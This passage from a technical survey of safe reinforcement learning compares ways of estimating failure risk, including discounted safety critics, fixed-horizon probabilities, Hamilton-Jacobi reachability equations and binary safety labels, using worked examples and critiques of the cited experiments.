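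The networks more often flagged patients who later died than patients who survived, and they showed differences between the treatments doctors gave and those the method rated as secure. Fatemi and colleagues concluded that dead-ends exist in real clinical data. But nobody can test this directly for a given patient, because each patient receives only one course of treatment. Taking the minimum over treatments also makes the estimate sensitive to errors. If the network underestimates the risk of a treatment that doctors rarely gave, the estimate can wrongly suggest that a dying patient could still be saved.

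### What discounting does to the number

Hospital stays end, but many control tasks could go on indefinitely. On the risky route in the two-route example, the recursion gives F = 0.0001 + 0.9999F, so F = 1. On the safe route it gives F = F, which any value satisfies. Most safety critics therefore discount the risk, which guarantees a unique solution, but that solution is no longer the probability of failure.

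Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, state the meaning precisely. If T is the number of steps until the first failure, then

discounted risk = expected value of γᵀ, counting 0 if the system never fails

With discounting, a low value can mean that failure is unlikely or that it is far away. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, certain failure in 100 steps has a value of 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of failing immediately. The discounted value is also the probability of failing before the run stops, if the run continues with probability γ at each step.

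For an agent that always takes the risky route, the different measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Discounted risk, γ = 0.7 | 0.0003 |
| Discounted risk, γ = 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Discounted risk, γ = 0.999 | 0.091 |
| Probability of failure within 1,000 steps | 0.095 |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 |

A designer who set a limit of 1% and used a critic with γ = 0.99 would approve the risky route, because the critic's estimate of 0.0099 is just below the limit. The route's actual probability of failure over 1,000 steps is almost ten times the limit. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the estimate close to this probability, but bootstrapping then needs about ten times as many sweeps to converge.

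Practical safety critics often discount far more heavily. SQRL's default settings are γ_safe = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. An action that leads to certain failure seven steps later scores 0.7⁷, or 0.08, and passes the filter. In one maze task, Recovery RL used a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, so a certain collision three steps away passed. In a deterministic system, such a critic flags a state if failure is fewer than

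log(threshold) / log(γ)

steps away. This is the cut-off k from outcome labelling in another form, and it can be too short in the same way.

Thresholds on these critics are therefore not failure probabilities, although papers often describe them that way. Srinivasan and colleagues show that their threshold controls how cautious the agent is. At 0.05, the agent walked around the lava pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge. But the risk discount factor in that task was 0.65, so a certain fall five steps away scored only 0.12, and the threshold of 0.2 didn't limit the chance of falling to 20%.

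Heavy discounting can make it easier to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic at different discount factors and found that higher values gave earlier warnings. When the factor was too high, the risk estimates spread so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. If an imperfect policy is likely to crash eventually from almost any state, the undiscounted failure probability is close to 1 for nearly all of them, but discounting still ranks them by how soon the crash will come.

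### Counting down to a fixed horizon

The most direct solution is to ask about a fixed number of steps. Let F_n(s) be the probability of failing within n steps. Then F_0(s) = I(s), and

F_n(s) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × expected value of F_(n−1)(s′)

Each estimate depends only on an estimate with fewer steps left, so the calculation ends after n rounds and has a single answer even without discounting. For the risky route, it gives a failure probability of 0.095 at n = 1,000.

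*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (Hashima, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) turns finding the safest policy into a standard reinforcement learning problem by adding the remaining time to the state. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the end of the horizon without a failure, and 0 otherwise. The expected return then equals the probability of staying safe, so any standard algorithm that maximises return also finds the safest policy.

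They applied the method to a simulated power grid in which failures develop slowly. In one run, a transmission circuit tripped at 10 seconds, a generator reached its limit at around 90 seconds, and the voltage collapsed at about 300 seconds. With one-second steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would have reduced the weight of a collapse 290 seconds after the disturbance to only 0.05. The learned risk rose with the horizon length and the generator's output, as engineers would expect, and adjusting the voltage target reduced it. This approach makes the learning problem larger, because the network has to learn the risk for every remaining time as well as every state.

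A correct probability at each step is not enough to limit the total probability of failure. If the agent takes the risky route once and then returns to the safe one, its risk is only 0.0001. A filter that applies a 1% limit at each step will approve this choice however often the agent repeats it.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) address this by dividing the total risk limit among the steps. Their shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is below that step's share. With a total of 1% over 1,000 steps, equal shares are 0.00001 each, and the shield blocks the risky route completely. Shares slightly above 0.0001 would allow about 99 risky steps and none afterwards. To train the backup policy, they penalize every violation equally, whenever it occurs, so that delaying a failure brings no benefit. They note that Recovery RL lacked explicit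 guarantees of this kind. Their proof requires the shield to check the risk correctly, which is hard when the shares are this small and failures are rare.

### Correcting for the discount

Instead of avoiding discounting, one can try to undo it. The discounted risk is the product of two quantities:

discounted risk = probability of failure × average of γᵀ over the runs that fail

Dividing the discounted risk by the average of γᵀ recovers the failure probability. On the risky route, both are 0.0099, so the result is 1, which is correct.

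*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this average a compensation factor. The paper uses it to correct the estimated probability of reaching a goal without failing on the way, because discounting makes long but reliable routes look unreliable. The correction is harder to apply to rare failures because the agent must then estimate the average from failed runs, and a competent agent has far fewer of these than successful runs.

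### Ranking states when failure is certain

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *EigenSafe* that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state, unless some policy can keep the system safe with probability 1, so this probability can't show which states are safer. Their method instead measures how quickly the probability of survival falls.

Suppose a robot is always in one of two places, the centre or the edge of a platform. From the centre, it stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and falls off with probability 0.1. It will eventually fall from either place. If Z_t is the probability of surviving t steps, then

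Z_(t+1)(centre) = 0.9 × Z_t(centre) + 0.1 × Z_t(edge)

Z_(t+1)(edge) = 0.5 × Z_t(centre) + 0.4 × Z_t(edge)

After enough steps, both probabilities shrink by the same factor, about 0.985 per step, and the probability from the edge remains about 0.85 times the probability from the centre. In general, for large t,

Z_t(s) ≈ constant × φ(s) × λᵗ

The dominant eigenvalue λ measures the safety of the policy as a whole, and the eigenfunction φ ranks the states by safety. λ is 0.9999 on the risky route and 1 on the safe route. Jang and colleagues learn λ and φ from recorded transitions by repeatedly applying the survival equation and rescaling the result. A version of φ defined on state-action pairs can also filter actions.

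In tests on simulated robots, their method achieved rewards and safety comparable to those of recent methods. A robot arm that had learned a food preparation task by imitation also became safer when they used the score to choose among its proposed actions.

The method works well for comparing states, but φ has no natural scale. Multiplying it by 10 gives an equally valid answer, so a designer can't translate a limit such as 1% directly into a threshold on φ. The theory also assumes that the system can get from any safe state to any other before failing. A robot that can lock itself into a permanently safe position violates this assumption. If failures are as rare as one in 10,000 steps, λ differs from 1 only in the fourth decimal place, so a small error in estimating λ can make a risky policy look perfectly safe.

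### How first-failure risk relates to cumulative cost

First-failure risk excludes everything after the first failure. This is appropriate for a crash that ends the episode, but in many tasks an agent can touch a hazard and continue. Simsir and colleagues show that a first-failure critic can still help control the total cost in such tasks if the agent receives the critic's estimate as a penalty at every step.

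Let V(s) be the discounted first-failure risk, with discount factor γ_c, and let γ be the larger discount factor for the task reward. Let G be the expected discounted sum of V over all future states, and D the expected discounted number of future steps with a violation. They prove that

D ≤ G ≤ D / (1 − γ_c/γ)

The lower bound holds because V is 1 at every violation, so G counts each one. The upper bound holds because each violation also raises V in the states before it, by γ_c one step earlier, γ_c² two steps earlier, and so on. These contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum. With γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9, G is between 1 and 11 times D. With γ_c = 0.98, the upper limit is 99 times D, so G is less closely tied to D when the critic is more far-sighted.

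Within these limits, the sum depends on how the violations are grouped. With γ_c = 0.9, no other discounting and a predictable path for the agent, one ten-step contact adds about 19 to G, ten for the contact and nine for the approach. Ten separate one-step contacts add about 100, because each has its own approach. A cumulative cost would be the same in both cases. An agent that minimises G may therefore accept a longer contact to avoid several short ones.

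Simsir and colleagues correct for this by using both measures. Their agent maximises the task reward minus a multiple of V at the next state, so the critic provides a warning before any violation occurs. They adjust this multiple according to the actual total cost of recent episodes, as in the Lagrangian method. In ten simulated tasks with a budget of 25, they report returns competitive with other methods and far fewer violations on several tasks.

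The critic's training in this system also combines the two approaches. The critic's target is 1 if a violation occurs now and otherwise γ_c times its own estimate for the next state, as in a value function. The loss is the cross-entropy used for classifiers, with the target as a label that can take any value between 0 and 1.

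## Scoring the worst moment instead of the sum

A failure probability, like a yes-or-no label, doesn't show how close the system comes to failing. If engineers can measure that distance, an estimator can learn from every step, including steps in runs that never fail. But in a sum of distances, safe moments can offset a dangerous one, just as ordinary rewards can offset a rare penalty. Control theorists avoid this by keeping only the smallest distance in each run.

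### The smallest margin along the way

Suppose a warehouse robot passes a shelf in four steps, and we record its safety margin in centimetres. The margin is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it.

| Run | Margin at each step | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 40, −1, 70 | 169 | −1 |
| B | 20, 10, 10, 20 | 60 | 10 |

Run A's sum is almost three times run B's, even though the robot hit the shelf in run A. Scoring each run by its smallest margin makes run A a failure, whatever its later margins are.

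Hamilton–Jacobi reachability applies this score to the best policy:

V(s) = highest value, over all policies, of the smallest margin from s onwards

A negative V(s) means that the state is already a failure or that no policy can avoid one, while a positive V(s) means that some policy can. The natural threshold is therefore zero, whatever the task reward, whereas with a penalised return one has to find the right threshold for each task.

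A standard test problem, the double integrator, shows how V differs from the present margin. A particle must stay between positions −1 and 1, and the controller can accelerate it by at most 1 in either direction. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2. At position 0 and speed 1, the particle can stop at 0.5, so V is 0.5. At speed 1.5, it can't stop before 1.125, so V is −0.125. In this second case the particle will leave the allowed range, even though it is now at the centre, where the present margin is largest.

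The name comes from the differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time. Engineers traditionally solve it backwards in time on a grid of states, which limits them to about five state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a five-variable grid has 10 billion points.

### Why the equation needs a discount

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, replaced the grid with reinforcement learning. In discrete time, with m(s) as the safety margin, the equation to learn is

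V(s) = min{ m(s), highest V(s′) over all actions }

The worst moment is either now or later, and the agent can influence only what comes later, so a state's value is the smaller of its current margin and the best value the agent can reach next. The true value function satisfies this equation, but so do others. If a parked robot has a margin of 5 and can stay parked forever, its equation is V = min{5, V}, and every number up to 5 is a solution. Giving every state the lowest margin found anywhere also satisfies the equation, but marks every state as unsafe. Repeated updates can therefore settle on a wrong answer.

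Fisac and colleagues' solution, the discounted safety Bellman equation, adds a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × m(s) + γ × min{ m(s), highest V(s′) over all actions }

One can derive the equation by supposing the episode continues after each step with probability γ. If the episode stops, the worst margin is the current one, and if it continues, the worst margin is the smaller of the current one and the value of the next state. For the parked robot, the equation becomes V = 5(1 − γ) + γ × min{5, V}, whose only solution is V = 5.

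The solution is unique for every state because the update is again a contraction. Taking the minimum with m(s) can't widen the gap between two candidate functions, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value.

The continuation interpretation is only approximate, because the equation compares the present margin with an average over possible stopping times. Suppose the margins are 1, then 2, then 0 forever, and γ is 0.5. The average worst margin up to the random stopping time is 0.75, but the equation gives 1 because it averages the 2 with the later 0 before comparing the result with the present margin.

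Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had proposed a related discounted problem, also with a unique solution, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Fisac and colleagues validated the new equation by comparing Q-learning results with exact and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than a grid can handle. As with other Bellman updates, the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

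### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

A robot can often stay safe by standing still, so safety alone rarely describes the whole job. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to tasks in which the system must reach a goal and avoid failure until it gets there. Let g(s) be a goal margin, positive inside the goal. With signs changed so that positive means success, their undiscounted equation is

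V(s) = min{ m(s), max{ g(s), highest V(s′) over all actions } }

The max lets the agent choose the best moment to arrive, and the min cancels any arrival that comes after a failure.

Reaching the goal and staying safe can't be solved as separate problems and then combined. From some states, a robot can do either but not both. From others, it will eventually fail but can reach the goal first. For example, a drone that will run out of power and crash may still deliver its parcel beforehand, and the reach-avoid score counts this as a success. A designer who also cares about what happens after the delivery has to include a safe landing in the goal.

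Discounting can only raise V in the safety problem, because the present margin is never lower than the worst margin from now on. The estimated safe set can therefore be too large. Discounting lowers V in the reach-avoid problem, because an episode that stops early counts as a success only if the system is already safely at the goal. Hsu and colleagues prove that the estimated set of successful starting states is never too large and approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

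They checked their results against exact and numerical solutions where these existed, and used repeated simulation for two larger systems. For deep networks, which lack this guarantee, they treated the learned policy's proposed actions as untrusted. A supervisor uses a model to predict the system's motion, checks the proposed actions and overrides them if necessary, so the guarantee of no violations comes from the supervisor.

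### Three learning rules on the same data

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison between the worst-moment rule and the failure critics, in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*. They trained three safety critics on the same transitions, collected by a policy that acted at random. One used Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation. The other two used the update rules from SQRL and from conservative safety critics, which learn from a signal of 1 at failure and 0 otherwise.

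Chen and colleagues tested the critics on two problems with known answers, the double integrator and Dubins' Car. Dubins' Car is a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer, and its task was to reach a circle around the origin. They supplied the best controller for each problem, so every critic had to estimate the outcome of a known policy from another policy's data. They trained the critics for 25,000 updates on the double integrator and 50,000 on Dubins' Car, with five random seeds, and compared the critics' scores with the true labels on a grid of states.

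Chen and colleagues evaluated the critics by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a critic ranks a randomly chosen safe state as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose it because the SQRL critic's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. In theory, every safe state has a risk of exactly zero, but a trained network rarely outputs that value.

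| Learning rule | Double integrator | Dubins' Car |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | AUROC close to 1 | AUROC close to 1 |
| SQRL | Reasonably good | Poor |
| Conservative critic | Worse than SQRL | Worse than SQRL |

The worst-moment rule's results also varied very little between seeds. Chen and colleagues had tuned both competitors and reported their best settings. For the conservative critic, they selected a conservatism weight of 0.01, the smallest in their search. This critic also used a discount factor of 0.99, while SQRL used 0.9, so conservatism alone may not explain its poorer result.

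The main caveat is that the worst-moment rule was trained on distances, while the other two rules were trained only on failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a car can measure its distance to an obstacle far more easily than it can learn from collisions. That is a good practical argument for using distances when they are available. But the experiment changed both the signal and how it was combined over time, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from taking the minimum. A fairer test would give all three rules the same signal.

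The tests were also small, with two and three state variables and no randomness in the dynamics. Dubins' Car was a goal-reaching problem, so only the double integrator tested avoiding failure. Neither test covered the case where failures are rare in the data.

Chen and colleagues also applied the worst-moment rule to a simulated racing car, using a critic that learned from camera images and speed. During training, the margin was the distance to the road's edge, and a safety policy took over when the critic's score fell below 3 metres. For comparison, they calculated a fixed critic from a simplified model of the car. At first, an agent with the fixed critic drove at less than 10 kilometres per hour but completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% for an ordinary learner. As the agent learned to drive faster, the fixed safety policy's full braking made the car lose traction and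 spin. The learned safety policy recovered more smoothly. Even when the distance to the road's edge is exact, the critic's value is only as reliable as the safety policy used with it.

### When the discount moves the boundary

Discounting can make an unavoidable failure look safe. Suppose a car is bound to pass through margins of 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the true value is −1 from the start. At γ = 0.9, the discounted safety equation gives the first state a positive value, 0.12. If the car instead stayed at a margin of 5 until a sudden failure at −1, it would look safe 19 or more steps before the failure at γ = 0.99, and 183 or more steps before it at γ = 0.999.

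A common remedy is to raise γ during training. Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.85 to 1 in their racing and Safety Gym experiments. Starting with a lower γ makes early learning stable, and raising it makes later estimates more accurate, but the contraction weakens as γ rises and disappears at 1.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself instead. For avoiding failure, the value becomes the smallest of m(s₀), γm(s₁), γ²m(s₂) and so on, under the best policy. In discrete time, it satisfies

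V(s) = min{ m(s), γ × highest V(s′) over all actions }

Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so a future failure still makes the value negative. The update remains a contraction because γ multiplies the next value. For the approaching car, the two equations give these values:

| Steps to failure | Present margin | Discounted safety equation, γ = 0.9 | Discounted margins, γ = 0.9 |
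|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.12 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.42 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

El-Hajj and colleagues used a known model of Dubins' Car in a test where it had to avoid a circular region. The boundary learned with discounted margins closely matched an undiscounted reference solution. They haven't yet proved that learning with a neural network converges, and they leave random dynamics and disturbances to future work.

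Keeping the sign also has a drawback. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted margins of a safe run shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero and the value no longer shows how much safety margin the system has. States where failure is unavoidable but still far off have values just below zero. At the discount rate in the experiments, a failure five seconds away counts for only 0.7% of its margin, so a small error in the network could hide it. Value functions trained only on a penalty have the same weakness.

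Like the worst-moment score, a sum preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states, as long as no term can offset a failure. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a running cost whose total is negative for exactly the states that can reach a given set.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, remove the discount altogether by limiting the question to a finite period. They divide the period into time slices and work backwards from the last one, where the value is simply the margin. In each earlier slice, they solve

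V_now(s) = min{ m(s), (1 − β) × V_later(s) + β × highest V_now(s′) over all actions }

V_later is the finished solution for the next slice. The weight β equals Δt / (Δt + Δs), where Δt is the time between slices and Δs is the time the system takes to reach s′. Because β is below 1, the update is a contraction. With equal time steps, β is 0.5 and each sweep halves the error. The remaining weight goes to a value already computed for the same state instead of the present margin. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the true undiscounted value as both time steps shrink, provided there are no neural network errors.

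Lee and colleagues tested the method on a vertically moving drone, a quadrotor with 13 state variables, and a network problem with 40 state variables. The competing methods trained neural networks to satisfy the differential equation directly. Contract2Reach found more accurate boundaries on the drone and the network problem and was less sensitive to the learning rate. The overall accuracy of the safe sets was similar across methods, which shows that a measure of volume can miss errors at the boundary, where a filter acts. To avoid calling unsafe states safe, Lee and colleagues also simulate the learned controller and keep the lower of the simulated and bootstrapped values. The method needs a model of the dynamics, and its results hold only for the chosen period.

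*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also works without a discount over a bounded period. It keeps discounted margins as an option because they reward reaching a goal sooner.

### Looking further ahead than one step

Even with the right equation, one-step bootstrapping passes a warning back only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks further along each recorded run. For each training example, it draws a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1 − λ), and takes the smallest margin over those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the network's estimate for the state at the end of those steps.

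The two parameters separate accuracy from stability. Raising λ lengthens the look-ahead, and the solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. Keeping δ below 1 guarantees a contraction whose factor is the average of δⁿ. With both at 0.99, the average look-ahead is 100 steps, yet each update roughly halves the error. An update of the discounted safety equation at γ = 0.99 reduces the error by only 1%.

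The researchers tested the method on a humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy. In simulation, a random disturbance pushed the robot towards danger at the start of each run. In each cell below, the first number is the share of the available warning time that the estimator gave before a failure, and the second is the share of unsafe states it scored as safe. The last column gives results for a network trained directly on the smallest margin in the rest of each run.

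| Test | One-step discounted rule | λ = 0.99 | Labels from whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22%, 49% | 100%, 0.2% | 100%, 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 22%, 60% | 98%, 6.5% | 99%, 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 23%, 60% | 99%, 6.1% | 100%, 2.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 62%, 45% | 81%, 20% | 84%, 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 14%, 72% | 74%, 31% | 80%, 23% |

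With λ = 0, the method looks only one step ahead and did about as badly in simulation as the discounted rule, so the longer look-ahead explains most of the improvement. However, the one-step rule might have improved with more than the 2,000 training updates used. Neither measure counts false alarms, so an estimator that always predicted failure would score perfectly on both. A drop in the predicted margin's mean squared error, from 1.04 to 0.09 on flat ground in simulation, partly addresses this concern.

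Labels from whole runs did at least as well as λ-Reachability on both measures in every test. Chen and colleagues regard these labels as an unrealistic ideal, because a finite run can't show what would happen after it ends and a robot in operation can't wait for every run to end. But when complete runs are available and the policy is fixed, the results give little reason to bootstrap. An engineer can record the worst margin that followed each state and train the network to predict it.

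A longer look-ahead isn't always better. When people pushed the real robot, λ = 0.5, which looks ahead two steps on average, gave 84% of the available warning time and missed 19% of unsafe states, slightly better than λ = 0.99. The researchers suggest that noisy body sensors made the distant future harder to predict. The longer look-ahead was much better for thrown balls, which follow smooth paths and were tracked by motion capture.

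### Random noise and the worst case

Classical reachability assumes the worst disturbance within given bounds. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) keeps this assumption in a discounted equation. The assumption is often too cautious when noise is random, because a one-in-a-trillion failure counts as much as a likely one.

Averaging over the possible next states is less cautious, but it again lets good outcomes offset bad ones. In the two-route example, suppose the margin is 5 before a failure and −1 after it. A worst-case analysis gives the risky route a value of −1, however rare the failure. With averaging and γ = 0.99, the discounted safety equation gives it 4.94, barely below the safe route's 5. The value becomes negative only if γ exceeds about 0.99998. Measuring distance helps with rare failures only if the system approaches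 them gradually, and on this route the margin stays at 5 until the failure happens.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two treatments. An adversary chooses the worst disturbance after seeing the agent's action, and the equation averages over any remaining randomness. They also combine safety with the task reward r in a single value:

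Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × min{ r, m(s) } + γ × min{ r + expected next Q, Q_safe(s, a) }

Q_safe is a separate estimate of the worst margin under the current policy. The expected next Q is computed assuming the agent takes its best action against the adversary. The second min caps an action's value at its Q_safe, so future reward can't make up for a negative Q_safe.

The cap must not restrict safe actions, so the designer has to scale up the margins. Rao and colleagues prove that a sufficient scale is

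(2 − γ) × highest reward / [ (1 − γ) × smallest safety value that a safe policy can have ]

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a smallest safety value of 0.1, the scale is 1,010. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite scale is guaranteed to be enough, though under some conditions the loss in task performance shrinks as the scale grows. In practice, the researchers recommend setting the scale as high as training allows, so the designer still has to choose a number, as with a penalty.

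The safety proof also assumes that Q_safe is clearly negative for every action that could take the system out of the viability kernel under some disturbance. The risky route breaks this assumption because its averaged value is almost 5. So the guarantee covers dangers that the adversary can reliably cause, but not rare accidents that leave the averaged value positive.

Rao and colleagues trained agents in 11 simulated environments with an adversary that disturbed them. Over 1,500 test runs per environment, the new method's average cost from violations never exceeded 0.03 per run. It also had the highest return in six environments. In four of the other five, the method with the highest return had more violations. On one walking task, for example, a Lagrangian method had a return of 3,963 and an average cost of 0.25, while the new method had a return of 2,870 and no recorded violations. Eight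 of the environments limited the robot's speed, which is easy to measure and changes gradually.

### Where no distance exists

For many harms, there is no obvious way to measure how close a state is to being unsafe. A speed limit gives this margin directly, but an insulting remark or a leaked medical record does not. Rao and colleagues list the need for a well-defined, continuous margin as a limitation, because such margins are often hard to specify outside controlled environments.

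For the undiscounted value in a deterministic system, only the sign of the margin affects which states count as safe. Replacing metres with centimetres, or squaring the positive distances, changes the values but not the boundary between safe and unsafe states. An engineer can therefore combine different measurements by taking the smallest. In the humanoid tests, Chen and colleagues combined the robot's balance and its distance from a ball with a contact signal that had one value for a hit and another for no hit.

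The scale of the margins matters in the discounted safety equation. For the car that fails suddenly at −1, a steady margin of 5 made an inevitable failure look safe when it was 19 or more steps away, at γ = 0.99. With a steady margin of 1, this happened only at 69 or more steps. Capping large margins therefore reduces the error, but it also removes some information about states far from danger.

If the only available signal is whether the harm has happened, the margin can be set to 1 before the harm and −1 afterwards. The undiscounted value is then 1 if failure is avoidable and −1 if it isn't. The estimator no longer gets early warning from a shrinking distance, and once again has to learn from failures.

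## Yes-or-no safety values and the need for known safe states

Discounting gives a safety value function a unique solution, but it can also make doomed states look safe. Castellano and colleagues drop the discount factor and allow only two values, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Their equation keeps doomed states on the unsafe side, but it has several solutions, including one that labels every state unsafe. The learner needs some known safe states to rule that solution out.

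### The equation on a five-position track

For a deterministic system, the binary Bellman equation is

b(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × lowest b(s′, a′) over all actions a′

where I(s) is again 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. An action is unsafe if the state has already failed, or if every action in the next state is unsafe. One safe action in the next state is enough to make the present action safe.

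Suppose a cart stands on a downhill track with five positions and can either brake or roll. At position 5 it has gone off the end. At position 4 the slope is too steep for the brake, so both actions take it to position 5. At positions 1, 2 and 3, braking keeps the cart where it is and rolling takes it down one position. We can fill in the labels from the bottom of the track:

- Position 5 is a failure, so both actions get 1.
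- At position 4, both actions lead to position 5, so both get 1.
- At position 3, rolling leads to position 4 and gets 1. Braking leads back to position 3, so its label depends on itself.

For braking at position 3, the equation reduces to b = min{b, 1}, which holds for both 0 and 1. The right label is 0, because the cart can brake forever. Every action at positions 1 and 2 then gets 0 as well. If we choose 1 instead, rolling from position 2 gets 1, and the equation for braking there again allows both 0 and 1. The equation has four solutions. The first marks positions 1 to 3 as safe, the second marks positions 1 and 2, the third marks only position 1, and the fourth marks none.

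More data can't rule out the last solution. If the cart brakes at position 3 for a year, the log contains a year of moves from position 3 to position 3, and these are consistent with either label.

### What the solutions have in common

Castellano and colleagues prove that every solution except "everything is unsafe" has two properties. A policy that starts in a state marked safe and takes only actions labelled 0 never fails, and no state outside the region marked safe can reach that region.

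Both follow from the equation. A state marked safe has an action labelled 0, which is possible only if the state hasn't failed and the next state also has an action labelled 0. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never fails if it keeps taking actions labelled 0. Conversely, if a state that hasn't failed has an action leading to a state marked safe, that action is labelled 0 and the first state is marked safe too. An exact solution can therefore leave out some safe states, but it never marks a state as safe if failure from there is unavoidable.

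The second property limits what a solution can leave out. Suppose we add a winch that can pull the cart up from position 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. The cart can now move between any two of the first three positions, so a solution that marks one of them safe must mark all three safe. The only solutions left are the right one and "everything is unsafe", and one known safe position rules out the second. Without the winch, knowing that position 1 is safe leaves three solutions, while knowing that position 3 is safe leaves only the right one, because the cart can roll to position 3 from the other two.

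The starting labels matter too. If a table starts with 0 everywhere and we apply the equation repeatedly, the 1s spread from position 5 to position 4 and then to rolling at position 3, where they correctly stop. If the table starts with 1 everywhere, every label stays at 1. With a neural network, starting at 0 offers little protection, because training it to output 1 near failures can also raise its output elsewhere.

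### A classifier that makes its own labels

The learning algorithm combines bootstrapping with classification:

1. The engineer supplies a seed set of state-action pairs known to be safe, and the network learns to output 0 for them.
2. The agent runs some episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network scores below one half, and stores the transitions.
3. For each stored transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the binary equation from the network's current outputs. Transitions that score at least one half go into an unsafe set.
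4. The network trains on the seed set and the unsafe set with the cross-entropy loss until it classifies every example correctly.
5. The algorithm recomputes the labels, because the network has changed, and retrains until the predictions and the new labels agree. It then collects more data.

All the safe labels come from the seed set, because a transition that scores below one half goes into neither set. Without the seed set, every training example would be unsafe, and a network that always output 1 would fit the data perfectly. Castellano and colleagues found that the seed set helped prevent this collapse.

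They call the resulting critics correct by design, which is too strong a claim for a trained network. The theorem requires the equation to hold at every state and action, but the algorithm checks it only on recorded transitions. If the cart never moves from position 4 to position 5 in the data, a network could mark position 4 as safe and still pass every check.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal. The agent could apply five levels of torque, and the seed set was a small grid of state-action pairs near the upright position. For comparison, they trained a critic with Fisac and colleagues' discounted safety Bellman equation, using the angle remaining before the pendulum reached the horizontal as the safety margin and a discount factor of 0.9999.

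Over five random seeds, the binary method had far fewer failures during training. After training, a policy that chose at random among the actions the binary method labelled safe almost never failed. The discounted critic matched this only with its most cautious thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

This reverses the result of Chen and colleagues, whose distance-trained critic beat critics trained only on failures. But the binary method here had known safe states and the discounted critic did not, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the equation. The training failures are also hard to compare. The discounted critic's exploration factor started at 0.95 and never fell below 0.57. If this was the share of actions chosen at random without screening, it would explain many of the failures. The pendulum has only two state variables and no noise, and Castellano and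 colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Tiny risks and certain failures get the same label

A yes-or-no label needs a rule for actions that only sometimes lead to failure. Castellano and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics but allow random policies, and give a policy the value 1 if it has any positive chance of failing. The risky route in the two-route example therefore gets 1, the same value as a route that fails at every step. This rules out the risky route completely, even if the designer would accept using it occasionally. If rare disturbances can be arbitrarily large, every action may get 1.

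An earlier method applies the strict rule to random dynamics. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use a table that starts with every action marked safe. The learner tries the remaining actions at random, and permanently removes an action if it causes damage or leads to a state with no actions left. It needs no seed set because an action stays safe until there is evidence against it. If the learner can try any action in any state, as in a simulator, the expected number of tries needed to find every unsafe action is at most

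(L + 1) × (N / ρ) × log(N + 1)

Here N is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action causes damage. This bound does not depend on the discount factor or the required accuracy of the return, while standard bounds for learning a nearly optimal policy depend on both. This supports the paper's claim that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one.

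In the two-route example, the learner would remove the risky route after 10,000 tries on average, because one failure is enough. Estimating the route's failure rate to within 10% takes about a million tries. Answering the yes-or-no question takes about a hundredth as many, but only because the answer doesn't include the size of the risk.

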